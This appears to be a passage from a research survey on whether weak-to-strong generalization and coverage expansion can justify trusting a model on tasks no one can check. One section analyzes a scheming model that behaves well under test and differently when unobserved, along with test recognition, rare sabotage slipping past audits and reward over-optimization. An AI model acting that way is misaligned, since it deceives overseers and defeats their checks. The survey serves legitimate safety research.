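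Neither remedy reliably solved any of the three problems. Ensembles sometimes did better than single probes, as on the political statements, and mixing in easy labels sometimes helped too. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to have equal influence made the results worse when the professor's opinion was present. The tests may overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used true labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

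### How strong the case for salience is

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they compared truth with competing features of very different strength. The results favored truth when the competing feature was Bob's mistakes or a change of tense. They favored it less when the competing feature was a professor's opinion, political leaning or the tone of helpful text, all of which are common in pretraining data.

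The researchers also chose most of these rival features because they expected them to mislead models, so the failure rates show that such failures occur but not how often a trainer would meet one. A professor who endorses answers at random is artificial, and so is a dataset that mixes arithmetic with opinions on gun law. The political statements and online comments are more natural, although accuracy on the political statements also depends on how many of the facts a model knows.

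These studies also cover a narrow range of models and methods. Canavan and colleagues used two sizes of Llama 3.1 without further training, and had them answer without reasoning first. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results do not show how the student models of Burns and colleagues would behave. Clymer and colleagues did test fine-tuning, but on a model from 2023. The evidence on model size is mixed. The larger Llama did far better on the malware task, but larger reward models were no better at avoiding wrong rules.

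None of the experiments tests a human simulator directly. A direct test would require questions that people get wrong, labels that reflect what people believe, and a reliable source of the true answers. Clymer and colleagues use only tasks that people can judge, and they warn that a model can do well on these tasks by imitating human judgment.

"Salience" also explains little so far. Because most methods followed political leaning, Canavan and colleagues infer that it is more salient than factual correctness, so the term partly restates the result. An independent measure would have to predict, before training starts, which feature a model will follow, as the low-degree rule sometimes does for small networks. The closest so far is the baseline of Clymer and colleagues, which needs no training, but computing its accuracy on T requires true labels from T. A trainer without those labels can still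 count how often a student agrees with the baseline, but high agreement might mean either that the student prefers familiar text or that the familiar answers are correct.

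## Whether coverage expansion can justify trust on tasks no one can check

Anyone who relies on a student's answers in T, where no one can check them, has to infer that they are mostly right from evidence that people can check. Coverage expansion suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Label accuracy: the labels on S are mostly right.
2. Expansion: every sizable set of mistakes the student could make on T has neighbors in S.
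3. Separation: neighbors share a true label.
4. Consistency: the student gives neighbors the same label, in actual use as well as in tests.

As in the proof by Lang and colleagues, a student that made many mistakes on T would then also disagree with many accurate labels on neighboring inputs in S. A student that fits the labels on S well therefore can't be wrong on a large part of T.

A simplified relative of the 2024 bounds shows how much each premise matters. Let d be the share of S on which the student disagrees with the labels, α the share of those labels that are wrong, and c the expansion factor from T to S. Let μ be the share of T with a neighbor in S of another true class, and r the share of T that gets a different label from some neighbor in S. Then

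error on T ≤ μ + r + (d + α)/c.

The first two terms count every input that violates separation or consistency as a mistake. Any other mistake on T forces mistakes on its neighbors in S, where the student's error is at most d + α. If d is 2%, α is 3%, c is 0.5, r is 1% and μ is zero, the bound is 11%, and it rises to 51% if μ is 40%.

| Premise | Term | Can a trainer test it without true labels from T? |
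|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | α | Yes, by rechecking a random sample of S |
| Expansion | c | Only in part |
| Separation | μ | No |
| Consistency | r | Yes, for the inputs in the test |

Rechecking S finds only the errors that the checkers can recognize, so it works best if S contains only tasks that people judge well.

To check expansion, a trainer can search S for neighbors of each input in T. Suppose the search finds at least one neighbor for 90% of T. Any set of mistakes larger than 10% of T then includes some inputs with neighbors, but c depends on how many neighbors the set has. If 30% of T has all its neighbors in the same 1% of S, a student can be wrong on all of that 30% and disagree with only 1% of the labels. The method Lang and colleagues used to estimate c doesn't help here, because it starts from a student's actual mistakes on T, and finding those requires true labels.

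No such test exists for separation. Any test without true labels from T can use only the inputs, the labels on S and the student's behavior. If every input in T had the opposite true label, all of this evidence would be the same, so the test would give the same result. But neighbors across S and T that had shared a label would no longer do so.

People can sometimes see that two inputs must have the same answer without knowing what it is, as with two wordings of one unsolved equation. This confirms separation between inputs within T. But anyone who can see that an input in T has the same answer as a labeled input in S has labeled it, so it belongs in S. Evidence for separation between S and the inputs that remain in T has to come from another source, such as a theory of how the student generalizes or experience with similar tasks.

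### Who would rely on generalization, and for what

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, calls using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks no one can check a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan of it. He still sees uses for the method that avoid this leap. A developer could validate a model trained in some other way by scoring its answers with a reward model that has generalized from human labels. A disagreement between the two would reveal a problem even if neither model is trustworthy alone. The method could also reduce the number of labels needed for *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help people judge AI outputs, usually by using other AI systems.

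*Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* goes further and argues that weak-to-strong generalization is a model of the oversight problem that is useful for developing methods, but is not itself a method.

Other researchers expect more from generalization. Sun and colleagues present easy-to-hard training as a way to perform well on tasks where human supervision may not be available. Hase and colleagues concluded that overseeing advanced models may be easier than researchers had thought. Both results come from benchmarks with known answers, so they show that the four premises can all hold, at least roughly, on tasks that someone can check.

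Radhakrishnan, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, suggest training the student on tasks that people can check but that may be as hard as the ones they can't. Designing secure cryptographic protocols, for example, may be as difficult as research on AI safety, and people may judge it better only because they have worked on it for longer. A student trained on cryptography would have to generalize to a new subject but not to harder tasks. The researchers expect this to be easier, though they call it far from guaranteed and think that generalization to harder tasks will eventually be necessary too. Putting difficult tasks in S may give the inputs in T closer neighbors, but it doesn't test separation between the two subjects.

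They also recommend combining generalization with better oversight. In one example, a person reads a model's critique of two responses, chooses between them, and rates their own confidence in the choice. A reward model then trains only on the confident comparisons. The person is an abstaining teacher. The critiques enlarge S, and the reward model has to generalize to whatever remains in T.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI systems do research on AI safety. They distinguish the true task, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, from a training proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If no one can evaluate the true task, no one can directly measure whether training on the proxy carries over to it. They see two possible solutions, which are to understand generalization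 well enough to predict it or to find better ways to evaluate the true task.

Some hope that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve models on uncheckable ones. For instance, models already write well, although no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so models probably learned to write well from feedback on similar tasks.

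Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, also says that aligning models whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem. By then at Anthropic, he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much of a year's work on them. But he thinks developers can postpone this problem, since they first need only a model as good as human researchers at alignment research. People could still read that model's work, and it could then help with the harder problem. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reading the work is enough, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and tends to leave the ones they miss.

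Developers sometimes set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, defined as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). No one appears to have published a safety case that rests on generalization alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a second AI system to point out flaws in the first one's answers, and lists research still needed to make this work. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on security and on isolating its models.

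### When the student can tell that no one is checking

A capable student could deliberately break the consistency premise. Leike warned in a 2023 post that superhuman models will probably understand when people are relying on answers they can't check, and that this would be a natural time for a model to turn on them. A *scheming* model, one that covertly pursues its own goal, could answer correctly on S and in every test, but answer differently where it recognizes that a wrong answer has no consequences. In the earlier example, r might be 1% in a test but 30% in use. The trainer would then calculate a bound of 11% when the correct one is 40%.

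Comparing answers across the boundary between S and T could expose such a model without any true labels, because the model would give different answers to some neighboring inputs. But this works only if the model doesn't detect that the comparison is a test.

Leike proposes checking whether a model's answer to a question is consistent with its answers to the parts of that question, its answers to rewordings, its own critiques and what researchers find in its internal activations. Each added check makes lying harder, and with enough of them, lying consistently might take more ability than the best models have. A model that passes every check is either truthful or an extremely consistent liar. The checks are less useful for catching consistent mistakes. The student that took satirical reviews at face value, for example, was fully consistent but wrong about 60% of them.

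In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) argued that getting models to use their full abilities on a task would also solve much of the problem of deception. If bad behavior is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor that uses its full ability will catch a model of similar size. A model waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave also has to spend some effort on every task checking whether the opportunity has arrived. Leike called this a bold claim and invited disagreement. One difficulty is that the monitor has to recognize kinds of bad behavior that no one has labeled, so the argument again relies on generalization.

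The evidence on test recognition comes from models whose work people can still read. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made its model Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests. Afterward, the model recognized tests less often and behaved better, and Leike concludes that recognition has had only a minor effect on Anthropic's measurements. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had not captured, which appeared during internal use of a long-running model. Unfamiliar inputs can cause such failures even if the model isn't scheming. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds for blocking them.

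Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest evaluating every method twice, once assuming the model is not scheming and once assuming it is. In the second evaluation, a *red team* produces copies of the model that try to defeat the method, and the method has to work anyway. They think this test is probably too strict for weak-to-strong methods. For example, some of these methods use a model's internal activations, and the red team would have to be free to reshape those activations in ways that a real scheming model probably could not. They don't see how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but they don't consider this fatal. A commenter on their post predicts that no weak-to-strong method can pass the adversarial evaluation, but that some forms of scalable oversight will.

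### What a costly audit can establish

For some inputs in T, a true label may be available at great expense, for example from a team of specialists working for a week. If the auditors check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the highest error rate p compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 checks, p is 0.99%. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks without an error.

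This calculation doesn't depend on expansion, separation or the student's motives. It also largely avoids test recognition if the auditors choose the sample after the student has answered, because the student has no information about which answers they will pick.

But the limit applies only to the population from which the auditors drew the sample. Suppose they can check 70% of T with enough effort but cannot check the other 30% at all. The upper limit on the error rate for T as a whole is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 31%. A student that can tell the two parts apart could answer correctly only on the part the auditors can check. The limit also stops applying if the inputs change after the audit.

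Imperfect auditors weaken the result. If they notice 80% of errors of every kind, the limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If they never notice some kind of error, the audit sets no limit on how often that kind occurs. Rare but serious errors are also easy to miss. A model that sabotages one answer in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing an audit of 300 answers.

### Withheld labels and assisted judgment

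Researchers can also study the problem on tasks with known answers. In a *sandwiching* experiment, they withhold the true labels from the people and models doing the training, and use those labels only to score the result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that such experiments can use the model a developer plans to deploy, which removes doubt about whether results from one model apply to another.

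These experiments test all four premises together, including separation, but only on tasks that someone can check. Leike warned in his 2024 talk that such experiments won't scale, because eventually no human expert will be able to provide better labels.

Repeating the experiment on more tasks adds less evidence than independent experiments would, because the results share assumptions. Suppose ten experiments all indicate that a student is trustworthy, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten experiments depend on the same assumption, such as that the test tasks resemble T, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the probability is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues regard unrecognized correlations of this kind as a major source of false confidence.

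Leike describes a way to get partial labels on T itself. Someone deliberately adds a flaw to an answer of unknown quality, so the altered version is very probably worse than the original. A trainer can then test whether a reward model prefers the original. It is hard to make the flaws resemble natural ones. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code in which people had inserted bugs, and it became better at finding such bugs. People judged programs written by another model more accurately on average when they used its critiques, but the difference could have been due to chance.

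Assistance of this kind can move inputs from T to S. If it reduces T from 60% of all inputs to 20%, the argument has to cover only a third as many cases, and the newly labeled inputs may be similar to those that remain in T. But a persuasive assistant can lead people to accept wrong answers, which then enter S as labels and reduce label accuracy.

In one experiment that Leike describes, a model learned to solve grade-school math problems in a way that convinced a small checking model, while another learned to write convincing wrong solutions. As the models trained, people given 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. However, the solving model ended up much less accurate than it could otherwise have been. Bowkis and colleagues add that when a method splits a difficult judgment into smaller ones, some of those may still be hard, and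 existing methods provide no way to combine judgments whose errors are correlated.

### Sparse expert feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks where experts can judge only a small number of outputs. A reward model, called the proxy, scores the rest. Training against the proxy raises the expert's scores at first, but they later fall as the model being trained exploits the proxy's mistakes, which is called *over-optimization*. The method updates the proxy with new written feedback from the expert and then resumes training. The prompting version stops training at the first signs of over-optimization, while the fine-tuning version updates the proxy at fixed intervals.

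In one setting, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. Larger Claude models stood in for the expert. Success is measured as the share recovered of the improvement that comes from training directly on the expert's scores. That direct training used on the order of 100,000 scored outputs.

| How the proxy learns from the expert | Short stories | Research plans |
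|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

In coverage expansion terms, the proxy is a student that has to score outputs outside S, the set the expert has judged. Its agreement with the expert declined as the writing model was trained against it, because the model's outputs became less like those in S. A developer who measures a reward model's accuracy once, before optimization begins, may therefore overestimate how well it will guide training.

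The form of the feedback also mattered. A story proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimization within 200 training steps in every round, even though it had as much data as the fine-tuned proxy that recovered the full improvement.

Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and used a language model as a simplified stand-in for a human expert. This stand-in could judge any output on request, so the method addresses a shortage of expert time. Its repeated corrections would be impossible on tasks that no expert can judge.

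### Letting the student abstain

A student could also decline to answer. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of T, and abstaining on a fifth of T removes half of its errors. Its error rate on the remaining answers is then 5/80, or about 6%.

Abstention works best against failures of expansion, because a trainer can identify the inputs that have no neighbor in S without true labels and have the student decline them. It helps much less when separation fails, because misleading neighbors can make the student confident, as in the satire example. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested also did poorly at giving political opinions less extreme scores than math solutions, so a confidence threshold may not pick out the questions that a model can't answer. A strict threshold also leaves more of T unanswered, including many of the tasks people wanted help with.
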